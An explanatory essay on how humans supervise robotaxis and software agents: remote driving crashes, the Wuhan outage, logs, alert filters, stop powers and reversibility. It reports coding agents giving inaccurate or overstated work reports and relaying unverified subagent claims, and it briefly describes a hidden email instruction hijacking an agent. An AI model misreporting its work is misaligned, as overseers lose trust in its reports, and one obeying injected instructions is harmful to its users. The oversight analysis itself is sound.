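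### Learning to drive from a distance

Remote driving is possible with practice, and Vay, a car-sharing company, uses remote drivers on public roads. In a Las Vegas study, Hans and Adamy (2025), *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, 25 trainees drove 14,292 km remotely while a safety driver sat in the car. The safety drivers corrected trainees' mistakes 183 times, or about once every 78 km. Most corrections prevented something minor, such as failing to stop at a stop sign, but two averted a significant chance of damage to the car.

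Corrections fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and only slightly after that. Of the 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire, 11 said braking was the hardest part, because they could not feel the car slow down and had trouble judging speed and distance. When drivers braked late for a stop sign or red light, the car had usually been going faster than 12 mph.

Hans works for Vay, which also supported the research. The drives took place in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits up to 35 mph and a reliable connection. The count excludes technical failures and mistakes by other road users, so it is not the total number of times a safety driver was needed. The paper gives the distance driven as well as the number of mistakes, so readers can calculate a rate.

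### Tesla's three crashes under direct control

Tesla has told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, about three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Electrek quotes Tesla's filings in *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board requested support. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor wanted help with navigation, and the remote operator hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers.

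The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. It went onto a grassy slope, and as the operator tried to recover it, it hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. No one was injured. Tesla's wording makes clear that the operator was in control at the end, but not whether the operator or the software had driven the car onto the slope.

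Electrek sees a pattern in which the software gets stuck, a person takes over remotely, and the person crashes the car. These three cases fit that pattern, but Electrek found them in crash reports, which would never include an intervention that went well. Three crashes would be one in every hundred interventions if Tesla's staff had taken over 300 times, but one in ten thousand if they had done so 30,000 times. Tesla says its operators take over only in "rare cases", as Futurism reports, but it refuses to say how many because it considers the number a trade secret.

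Even if the number of takeovers were known, it would not be enough to compare these operators with ordinary drivers, because operators get the cars that are stuck at barricades and on dead ends, which are harder than an average street. It is also unclear from the filings whether delay, a poor view or bad judgement caused the crashes. The operator may have missed the stump because of a poor view, since someone standing on the grass might have found it. The fence is harder to explain that way, but a camera image can make a kerb look further away than it is.

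If takeovers are as rare as Tesla says, its operators get little practice from them. At 10 mph, an operator would need about 25 hours of continuous driving to cover the 400 km over which Vay's trainees improved most. Tesla could make up for this in training. Its speed limit keeps operators below the speeds at which Vay's drivers usually braked late, and probably explains why all three crashes were minor, though it is less reliable at preventing mistakes than at reducing the harm they cause.

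### The school bus in Austin

Remote assistance failed differently at the school bus in Austin, where a Waymo car stopped but drove on after an assistant in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to the car's prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was empty, the morning was clear, and the bus was on the other side of an undivided road. After the Waymo car stopped, three vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it. A fourth overtook the Waymo car on the right before the assistant answered.

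The car had correctly stopped on its own. The human's answer replaced that decision with an illegal one, which is the opposite of what remote assistance is for.

A slow connection is unlikely to have given the assistant outdated information, though Markey's office raised the possibility. The stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a picture half a second old should have shown them too. An assistant who looked at a much older part of the recording, from before the bus stopped, could have been misled, but that would be a problem with how they used the video.

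The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could answer either. A hurried viewer could also have seen four vehicles drive past and concluded that traffic was free to go. Both explanations are guesses. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not describe what was on the assistant's screen or how long they looked at it. The agency has not determined a probable cause. The section "Who answers when a supervised agent causes harm?" covers blame.

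Austin's school district had reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. In December 2025, a month before the assistant's mistake, Waymo had informed NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The preliminary account includes a human answer only in the January 12 case, so it does not establish how many of the others involved an assistant. It also gives no figure for how often assistants correctly identified a school bus, which could be very large and which Waymo has not published.

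### Comparing the two designs

Three crashes under direct control and one wrong answer under remote assistance do not show that assistance is safer. Tesla has to report a crash even when it only damages a bumper, but a wrong answer that causes no crash may leave no public record. The wrong answer in Austin came to light where the school bus had cameras to catch passing traffic and the district was already complaining about Waymo. An ordinary turn that an assistant wrongly approves does not get that scrutiny.

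The cases are more useful for showing how each design fails. Under direct control, the person must judge distances, speed and steering through a screen, and the Tesla operators hit stationary objects. Under remote assistance, the software handles all of this and the person supplies a fact or a choice. If the fact is wrong, the car competently carries out the wrong action. In the school bus case, the car would presumably still have braked for a child it detected in front of the bus, but it no longer treated the stop arms as a reason to wait.

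A speed cap gives some protection against clumsy steering, but it doesn't help when a supervisor gives the car a wrong answer, because the car then resumes normal driving. Waymo's unused tool for moving a stuck car at 2 mph would limit damage as Tesla's cap does, but the person using it still couldn't see a hidden stump.

Shorter takeover times would probably not have prevented these failures. The Waymo car was standing still, as were the Tesla in Houston and, it appears, the one that would not move forward in July. Tesla's staff may take over only at 2 mph or less, so its operators had time to look around before driving off, as far as traffic allowed. Studies of drivers who have a few seconds to avoid a collision do little to explain why someone with more time makes a mistake. When a robotaxi stops before calling for help, the supervisor's understanding of the scene matters more than how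 quickly they take over.

### Taking over a half-finished software task

A supervisor can make both kinds of mistake with a software agent. She can take over its tools and type the wrong command, or she can answer a question wrongly, for example by confirming that a database is a test copy when it holds real customer records. The agent then deletes the records quickly and without any error of its own, and no equivalent of a 10 mph limit slows it down unless somebody has built one.

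Supervisors find it harder to build situation awareness with software because more depends on what has already happened. Someone helping a stopped car needs to know where it is and what is around it, most of which cameras show, and the route it took hardly matters. A half-finished software task has often changed things in several places, and the next safe step depends on exactly which changes it made.

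Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one and stops after reporting 6,200 as done. The person who takes over has to find out whether all 6,200 arrived complete, and whether account 6,201 is now in both systems or in neither. If she starts over, thousands of customers may get two bills. If she trusts the count and continues from 6,201, customers whose accounts failed to move without an error message may get no bill. The agent may also have made choices that neither database records, such as skipping customers who had paid nothing for two years.

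She may need an hour to reconstruct all this, so neither the 2.72 seconds from driving studies nor a 250-millisecond network delay is much of a guide. The out-of-the-loop problem applies better here, because the people in Endsley and Kiris's experiment were making decisions with a program's help, which is close to what a supervisor of software does. A supervisor who thought about the agent's main choices and approved them as it worked, rather than just clicking, should need less time than one who only set the goal.

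Pausing the agent gives her time, as it did for the delivery truck, but customers keep paying bills and colleagues keep editing accounts. If she works on the accounts without pausing the agent, she and the agent may overwrite each other's changes.

Returning control to the agent can cause trouble too. Suppose a supervisor finds 40 faulty accounts, repairs them by hand and restarts the agent. Its working notes still describe the accounts as they were before the repair, so the agent may undo her changes. She has to tell it what she changed or make it reread the accounts before it continues.

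## What must a supervisor be able to see?

Suppose the billing agent has now copied the 10,000 accounts and asks its supervisor for permission to delete the originals. She can click "Approve" in a second. To decide well, she needs several pieces of information, each of which helps with a different decision:

| What she needs to know | What it helps her decide | In the billing example |
|---|---|---|
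| Which agent this is and for whom it acts | Whether it may ask for this at all | It works for the finance department, which owns the accounts |
| What it was told to do | Whether the request is part of the job | "Move the accounts" may not include deleting the originals |
| What it has done | Whether to accept the work so far | 9,940 accounts arrived and 60 did not |
| What it will do next | Whether to step in now | After the deletion, it will send out new bills |
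| What cannot be undone | How much checking the request deserves | The old system has no backup |
| How sure it is | Where to look first | It guessed how to treat 25 disputed bills |

Robotaxi assistants already know much of this from the setting. The company owns the car, the passenger has chosen the destination, and the cameras show most of what matters in the next few seconds. A supervisor of software agents may have to find out all six things.

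### Which agent is this, and for whom does it act?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to get such information. Agent identifiers show other people and programs that they are dealing with an agent, and sometimes which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions as they happen, and activity logs record them for later. The measures are mainly meant for deployers, the companies that run agents for users, because everything an agent receives and sends already passes through their systems.

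An identifier can be, for example, a line of text attached to an agent's request to a bank. The designer has to choose which actions carry it, who can see it and whether it identifies a particular agent. Chan and colleagues also suggest attaching an "agent card" that lists, for example, the agent's goal, its permissions and the people responsible for it. A regulator investigating a financial scam could then match the identifier on a suspicious payment to a card and ask the deployer to shut the agent down.

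*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven publish stable network details that let websites recognise them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests so that sites can verify where they came from. The index did not test how the agents behave, so some may identify themselves in ways their developers have not documented.

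Within a company, a supervisor may be unable to tell an agent's actions from its user's. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), systems often log both the same way. If a clerk's agent pays a false invoice, the record shows that the clerk paid it. The paper proposes a credential that names both the person and the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that identifiers should distinguish individual running copies, since the logs of ten copies of one agent would otherwise not show which copy took an action.

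Agents that hand work to other agents make this harder. *AIP* (2026) points out that under Agent-to-Agent, a protocol Google introduced for such handovers, agents describe themselves on cards that nobody verifies. If agent A passes a task to agent B, nothing confirms A's authority, limits what B may do or records the handover. The paper proposes signed tokens that carry the chain of delegation. Some companies have already built simpler protections. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google Cloud ties each agent's identity to the environment in which it runs, so that an agent can't reuse stolen credentials.

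A supervisor needs to know what an agent was supposed to do, as well as which agent acted. *AI Identity* (2026) describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a properly authenticated agent into misusing its own permissions. For example, a hidden instruction in an email might lead an agent to send a contract to a stranger. Every credential would be valid and the log would record the correct agent, so neither would show that the contract should not have been sent.

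### What was it told to do, and what has it done?

Activity logs can record an agent's instructions, tool use, memory changes and written reasoning. The deployer can keep one log and the provider of a tool can keep another. In the billing example, the deployer's log might contain 10,000 commands to create an account, while the new billing system's log lists only 9,940 as accepted. A supervisor would need both logs to see that 60 commands were not accepted.

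A supervisor will find it hard to judge a list of actions without seeing the instruction behind them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, give the example of an agent told to "update the project". That instruction does not by itself permit the agent to edit a colleague's record, even if its login allows it. A log may include the edit without showing which request, if any, authorised it.

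Supervisors often get less than a full log. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents they studied offer detailed traces of their actions, and six show only a summary of their reasoning. Twelve either have no usage monitoring or only notify users who have reached a usage limit.

Logs also help only once somebody reads them. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other harms take much longer to show. Chan and colleagues describe a company's hiring agent, in which a bias might become visible only after many decisions. To investigate, the company would need logs from long before anyone suspected a problem, possibly from agents it no longer uses.

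### Checking the agent's own report

Agents usually finish a task with a report in plain language, which may be all a busy supervisor reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified misleading claims in such reports and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated how well the task had gone. One agent had to give database tables the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether the tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But when a table already had a certain kind of key, the agent's code stopped before it reached that table's indexes.

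Agents sometimes report work they haven't done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counts 679 cases in which users said an agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. Because these are users' complaints, they don't show how often agents' reports are false. Tang and colleagues, cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes in which an agent departed from what its developer wanted. This figure doesn't show how often reports are false either, because it is a share of those episodes rather than of all sessions. Most of the episodes took up developers' effort and reduced their trust but did no damage, according to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026).

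A lead agent's report can also contain errors from agents working under it. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them", as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes. The supervisor may then read a confident summary of work that no agent or person has checked.

Independent evidence comes from a source that the agent did not write, such as the log of its commands. If an agent reports that it ran the tests and the log contains no such command, the claim is false. But a command in the log shows only that the agent tried something, so the supervisor also needs to look at the result. For the billing agent, that means counting the accounts in the new system and comparing their balances with the old ones. For a warehouse robot that reports putting a box on a shelf, the motor log shows that the arm moved and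 the gripper opened, and a weight sensor in the shelf shows whether the box is there.

The agent's report is still useful because the resulting state rarely shows how it came about. The supervisor may see that 60 accounts are missing from the new database, but not why. If the report mentions that the agent skipped customers who had paid nothing for two years, she can check whether the missing accounts belong to those customers. She might then find that 15 of the 60 were paying customers whose accounts had failed to copy, which she might never have learned from the report alone.

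A supervisor can decide what to check by looking for disagreements between an agent's plan, its report and its log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares the three by sorting the steps in each into the same six types of action. A step that appears in the report but not in the log may never have happened. A step that appears only in the log is something the agent did without mentioning it, which may matter more.

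Shi and DiFranzo looked for checks on agents' work in 63 papers, manuals and other public documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly described monitoring or traces, but only four described a clearly independent check of the results. The researchers deliberately chose detailed documents, and one main coder classified them. The counts describe what the public can read, not what companies do internally. A second model is not automatically an independent check, because if it reads only the first model's summary, it will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

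### What comes next, and can anyone undo it?

A supervisor who sees what an agent plans to do next can intervene before it happens. People are usually too slow to check every step, so Chan and colleagues expect software to do most real-time monitoring. This monitoring works best with clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on sending customer data outside the company. Neither a filter nor a hurried person can judge in a second whether a new supplier is trustworthy. Some dangers also appear only across many agents. Thousands of agents moving money between accounts at the same moment could overload a bank's systems, even though one agent doing so may be harmless.

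Irreversible steps deserve most of the supervisor's attention. Foster argues that agents should prefer reversible actions and should need stronger justification for the rest. This requires someone to mark which actions are reversible, which can be complicated. For example, a programmer can restore yesterday's version of some code but cannot recall the 3,000 emails the code has already sent.

The content of an approval screen matters as much as its timing. According to Shi and DiFranzo, before an agent buys a nonrefundable plane ticket, it should show the exact itinerary, the final price, the travellers affected and any restrictions. With only "Shall I proceed?" on the screen, the person lacks the information needed to catch a mistake, such as a flight on the wrong Friday.

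An agent's stated confidence would help a supervisor decide where to look if it were accurate, which she can test against past results. If an agent reported 95% confidence on each of 200 tasks and completed 150 of them correctly, she should treat its "95%" as 75%. A list of the specific guesses the agent made is often more useful than a percentage. The billing agent's supervisor can look at 25 disputed bills in an hour, but she can't do much with a 97% confidence figure for the whole migration.

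### How 17 developers oversee their agents

Software developers have access to most of the evidence described so far, including logs, tests and the finished code. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers what they actually look at. They held video interviews of about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the participants. All participants used agents for professional work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily.

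The developers began their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, though some used the default settings. They then planned the task with the agent and often split it into small pieces that were easier to test. One said he had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave the agent entirely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and contradict it hours later.

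Once the agent was running, most developers rarely followed its actions live, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suggest that small tasks made live monitoring less necessary. Developers also had reason to doubt the reasoning they could see. One estimated that an agent is wrong about why it did something 10% of the time, and sounds just as confident when it is wrong. This weakens the suggestion in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agents, whose intermediate reasoning developers can read, may in some ways be more transparent than human workers.

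Most of the effort went into reviewing finished work, which was harder than reviewing one's own. A developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent a long time working out code she had not written. If the agent corrected a mistake, it might also change other parts of the code, so developers had to review everything again. They coped with four shortcuts:

- They took the agent's plan as a description of what it had done.
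- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file names or parts of the code for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know.

The researchers consider these shortcuts necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. That is fair, but some shortcuts are riskier than others. In the database case, both tests passed but the code was still wrong, so anyone who read only the test results would have missed the error. One developer wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests and ignore the code altogether. That could work if the tests covered every requirement, but someone would have to notice any requirement they left out.

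Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects is the most worrying shortcut, because the supervisor stops checking where she is least able to catch an error. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement helps only if the agents make different mistakes, but Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied rely on three families of models.

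Developers adjusted their checking to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that colleagues depended on, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes. The interviews can't show how many errors got through, because the researchers asked developers about their habits and did not inspect their code. The participants also had generous budgets and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Someone who reviews a full day of an agent's work at once has more to read and probably skips more.

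### Nine real alerts among a thousand

More information can reduce oversight when there is more of it than a person can read. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A filter catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it raises nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of alerts are real, even though the filter classifies about 99% of all actions correctly.

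If each alert takes two minutes to check, checking the day's alerts takes almost 34 hours. A single supervisor can check 240 of them in eight hours and will come across about two of the nine harmful actions. She will catch those two only if she can still recognise a real alert after more than a hundred false ones. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval requests lead to fatigue and superficial consent. Automation bias can make the problem worse (see "Does human supervision make automated systems safer?").

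She may find more harmful actions with a filter that catches fewer of them but raises fewer false alarms. Suppose a stricter version catches 60% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises about 106 alerts, six of them real. She can check them all in three and a half hours and find all six, three times as many as before. But she never sees the four harmful actions that the filter misses, so this setting would be a poor choice if any one of them could be catastrophic.

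When software groups similar alerts, it determines what the supervisor knows and can hide important differences. If 200 agents send requests about a changed password, 199 may need the new password while the last has been trying to open an account it isn't allowed to use. Giving them all the same answer would let that agent in. The grouped alert should therefore show how the requests differ, for example by listing the account each agent wants to open.

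Agents may do some of the filtering themselves. Foster notes that an agent may have to decide whether a problem is worth a person's attention, though it can't report a problem it hasn't detected. Fixed rules are cruder but don't depend on the agent's judgement. A rule that every payment over $5,000 goes to a person applies even when the agent is certain the payment is correct.

A supervisor can't tell from her alerts what the filter has missed. In the first example, one harmful action is among the almost 99,000 that the filter let through. If she checked 100 of those at random every day, she would find such an action about once every two and a half years. Random checks can reveal that a filter has broken down completely, but they are nearly useless for measuring rare misses. It would be quicker to feed the filter known harmful actions in a test environment and count how many it catches.

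In a blog post also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan warns that information alone does not reduce risk and that delays in acting on it could be harmful. A company that buys a more sensitive filter without hiring anyone to read its alerts may catch fewer problems.

### What supervision reveals about other people

A supervisor who sees more of an agent's surroundings also sees more of the people in them. Robotaxi assistants, for example, can only rewind video that the car has recorded, so the car has to film pedestrians and other drivers before anyone knows whether the video will be needed. At a school bus, that means filming children. A camera inside the car could show an assistant whether a passenger was ill, but it could also show who the passenger was travelling with.

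Cameras in homes are more intrusive. Suppose a household robot stops at a bathroom door and sends video to a remote worker, who has to identify what is blocking it. The video may show medicines on a shelf or a guest who doesn't know that the robot has a camera. The owner may have accepted remote help when buying the robot, but the guest has not. A still image of the floor might be enough to identify the obstacle, without sound or a view of the rest of the room.

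In workplaces, the same recordings can become a way to supervise staff. A warehouse robot that films its route also records how often each worker stops to rest. The screenshots a software agent takes while filling in a form may likewise include a colleague's messages. Only nine of the 63 documents that Shi and DiFranzo examined dealt clearly with privacy or surveillance.

Chan and colleagues point out that when agents do many things for a person, a record of the agents' activity becomes a record of the person's life. That record may also be easier to collect because it passes through a few companies. They suggest giving each reader only as much detail as they need. For example, a regulator could get totals, a researcher could get logs without names, and an investigator could get a named person's record after showing a compelling need. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents*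 (2026) that the EU's AI Act does not adequately protect personal data when agents work across private and professional settings. The companies' own duties to disclose data are covered in "What do laws require of supervisors and operators?"

Real-time monitoring can avoid some of this risk to privacy, because a filter can block an action without storing a record of it. Some companies offer business customers language models monitored in this way, though Chan and colleagues report that Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. A short limit protects customers from later snooping, but if a customer finds a wrong payment after a week, the record that could explain it is gone. A company can reduce this conflict by keeping some records longer than others. It might delete video from a home within hours but keep a short entry for a year, listing the agent's identifier, its instruction and the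 action it took.

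## What must a supervisor be able to do?

A supervisor who spots a problem needs some way to change what the agent does. Seven powers cover most cases:

| Power | What it needs | When it comes too late | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a step | An agent that cannot act without the approval | The agent has already acted | Work stalls, or a hasty click lets a mistake through |
| Pause | A command that reaches every running part of the agent | The harmful step is complete | The agent stops halfway through a task or in a dangerous place |
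| Advise | A working agent and an accurate view of its situation | The agent has to act within a second or two | A wrong answer replaces a right decision |
| Narrow permissions | Access rules that the agent cannot change | The agent has already used the permission | The agent can no longer repair what it left unfinished |
| Take direct control | A fast link, a good view and practice | Events move faster than a person can react | The person makes errors the agent would have avoided |
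| Undo | A copy of the earlier state and a way to restore it | Other people have acted on the result | Good work done since then disappears |
| Shut down | A switch that works even if the agent is faulty | The damage is done | The agent's working notes vanish, and nobody knows what it had finished |

Requiring an agent to ask for approval is not a reliable safeguard if its login lets it act without approval. If the billing agent is supposed to ask before it deletes the old accounts but has permission to delete them anyway, a fault in its instructions could make it skip asking. The old billing system itself has to block the deletion until a person approves it. Approval also works less well when requests are constant, for reasons covered in "Does human supervision make automated systems safer?"

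A pause is safest between steps, so an ordinary pause should let a billing agent finish the account it is working on. A supervisor who sees the agent deleting the wrong records needs a separate command that stops it at once, even if that leaves an account half-finished.

Supervisors who are suspicious but unsure can narrow the agent's permissions. A billing agent, for example, could lose its right to delete accounts but continue copying them, so a false alarm would disrupt little of its work. Narrowing permissions does not recover anything that has already left the company, such as a customer list the agent emailed to a stranger.

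### Why a supervisor with a stop button may not stop anything

To intervene successfully, a supervisor must be able to act and must have a suitable action available at that moment. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, calls the first condition "oversight capability" and the second "intervention feasibility". Capability includes the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, situation awareness, and coordination with anyone who shares the job. Feasibility depends on how often the supervisor has to intervene, how much effort and money that takes, how urgent the problem is, and what harm could follow from acting wrongly or not at all.

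Suppose a software agent is emailing customers the wrong prices at 3 am. The engineer on duty sees the emails, has the right login and wants to stop them, but the only switch also turns off the company's order system. She has the capability, but the intervention is barely feasible because it would stop all sales. More training would not help her, but a separate switch for email would. Another company might have that switch but allow only a director, who is asleep, to use it. There, the intervention is feasible, but the engineer lacks the authority to make it.

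A supervisor's willingness to intervene is easy to overlook because it does not appear in a system diagram. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an agent's output quickly. A clerk whose bonus depends on paying suppliers on time, for example, has a reason not to pause the agent. Failures of coordination can be just as easy to miss. When the researchers applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two formally assigned overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other.

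The researchers also tried the framework on air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. These exercises tested whether it was practical to use, and cannot show that it prevents harm. The framework is most useful for finding which condition is missing, because strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. A skilled and willing supervisor who lacks the password cannot stop the system. Gaube and colleagues write that in the worst arrangements, people have "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

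### Safe fallback states

An agent that no supervisor can reach depends on its safe fallback state. It must be able to enter that state using whatever still works, and remain in it without endangering anyone until help arrives.

Simply stopping often fails that test. A hovering drone will fall when its battery runs out, so it has to land before then. An insulin pump that loses its glucose sensor may be safer delivering a preset dose than none. A car that stops in a fast lane is safe only if every driver behind it notices. Suppose a driver is doing 80 km/h when the van ahead swerves and reveals a stationary robotaxi 40 metres away. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 33 metres before it begins to brake, and it hits the robotaxi at about 70 km/h.

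The right fallback depends on what has failed. A car that has lost contact with its operations centre may still be able to reach the shoulder using its cameras and steering, but a car that can no longer detect its surroundings should not attempt this. If every fault triggers an immediate stop, the software does not have to make a difficult decision, but many cars will stop in a traffic lane when they could have driven out of it.

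### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese internet company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, a city in central China. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 driverless cars there (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm (Caixin Global, *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026), and a traffic officer said that at least 100 cars were affected (The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*).

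Some robotaxis stood in the fast lane with traffic passing on both sides, according to Tech Brew's *the day the robotaxis froze* (2026). Wuhan's ring roads made this worse because they are mostly elevated expressways that are hard to leave on foot. The car doors opened, but several passengers stayed inside because they were afraid of the traffic. The police reported no injuries, though online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

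Some passengers reached Apollo Go's staff much faster than others. One man saw a message on his screen that help would come in five minutes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). He waited ten, pressed the SOS button, got through in well under a minute and left the car. A 26-year-old livestreamer called Luka needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). The staff told him to stay in the car, which was on an expressway. After an hour he called the police, who arranged for someone to drive the car to a safe place.

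A third passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a car that stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that nobody answered his calls, and that after about half an hour an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Lu said the car moved off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. He still did not dare to get out, and left after 11 pm when the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. Journalists found these passengers partly through social media, where people with bad experiences are more likely to post, so their accounts do not show how long a typical passenger waited.

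In their preliminary finding, the police gave the cause as a "system failure", without specifying which system failed or why. In April, a city transport official promised to publish the results of an investigation. By late July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still had not.

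Other explanations come from people outside the investigation or from unnamed sources. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. Industry insiders quoted by HK01 suspected that something unexpected had triggered a safety self-check that stopped the cars. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes a cloud failure without naming a source.

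These accounts could all be wrong, or they could all be true, since a failed server could have disconnected the cars and a self-check could then have stopped them. Lu's car moved to the side later in the evening, so its steering and sensors were probably working by then. That fits Zhu's explanation, but it is evidence about only one of a hundred cars.

The Next Web wrote that the cars did not activate an emergency protocol, while the insiders thought that stopping was the protocol. A car standing in its lane with its hazard lights blinking fits both descriptions. If the insiders are right, the self-check worked as designed but was unsuitable for an elevated expressway. The insiders also compared Wuhan with Waymo's stoppage in the San Francisco blackout, but Waymo traced much of that stoppage to an overload of requests to its staff, and the Wuhan police did not mention such an overload.

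That night, Apollo Go's staff could talk to passengers and send colleagues, but for long periods they apparently had no feasible way to move the cars. More people on the phones would have reassured passengers sooner, but would not have cleared any lanes. In Luka's case, the problem ended when somebody sat down and drove.

Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that Chinese regulators had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. The regulators began issuing them again after a safety review that ended in late June, and Apollo Go was back in three Wuhan districts by early August.

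China also finished a mandatory safety standard for automated driving that summer. The June draft allowed remote assistance but barred cars from depending on it to drive, according to 王's *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (2026). A car that lost its link would have to reach a safe stop with its own systems. The final standard specifies when and how cars must carry out such "minimum-risk strategies" and takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). Such a rule addresses the Wuhan problem whichever explanation is correct, as long as the fault leaves the car able to drive. It would still have to define a safe stop strictly enough to rule out stopping in the fast lane.

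### When stopping a software agent is too late

Stopping a software agent achieves little if the harm is already done. Suppose an agent sends $8,000 to the wrong bank account, and a clerk notices 20 minutes later and shuts the agent down. The shutdown does not bring the money back. The clerk can ask the bank to recall the payment, but whether that works depends on the bank and on whether the recipient has already spent the money.

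A deleted database may be recoverable, depending on how somebody set up the backups months earlier. If the last backup ran at midnight and the agent deleted the database at 4 pm, the restored copy will be missing 16 hours of work. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and nobody notices the loss for 40, the backups that contained the data will be gone. A backup also offers no protection against an agent whose login lets it delete the backup.

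Stopping an agent may not stop the other agents it has started. Suppose an agent has started five helpers, each with its own login, to email customers about overdue bills. The supervisor finds that the amounts are wrong and stops the first agent. Her screen shows "stopped", but the helpers keep sending emails. She would have to find and stop each helper, or cut off all five from the email system.

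One remedy is to give each helper permissions that expire after five minutes unless the first agent renews them. When that agent stops, the helpers lose access within five minutes, even if nobody remembers they exist. At ten emails a minute each, five helpers could still send 250 wrong emails before their permissions expire. If that is too many, the designer needs a shorter expiry time or a limit on the number of emails.

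### Checking before an irreversible act

All three cases come down to time. A supervisor can reverse a mistake only if she notices it, decides what to do and carries out the remedy while reversal is still possible:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time during which the action is reversible

If an action is irreversible as soon as it is taken, the right-hand side is zero and nothing the supervisor does afterwards can satisfy the condition, so any useful check has to come before the action.

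A delay before an action takes effect gives the supervisor time to intervene, but it must cover both the time between her reviews and the time she needs to investigate. Suppose a company holds every payment for 24 hours and a clerk reviews the list each morning at 9:00. She won't see a mistake made at 9:05 until almost a full day later, and if she then needs an hour to investigate, the payment will go out before she finishes. Over a weekend, the time between reviews grows to three days.

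The company can reverse an action for as long as it keeps the backups. The billing agent could also lock the old accounts for 60 days before deleting them, so customers have time to complain about missing bills.

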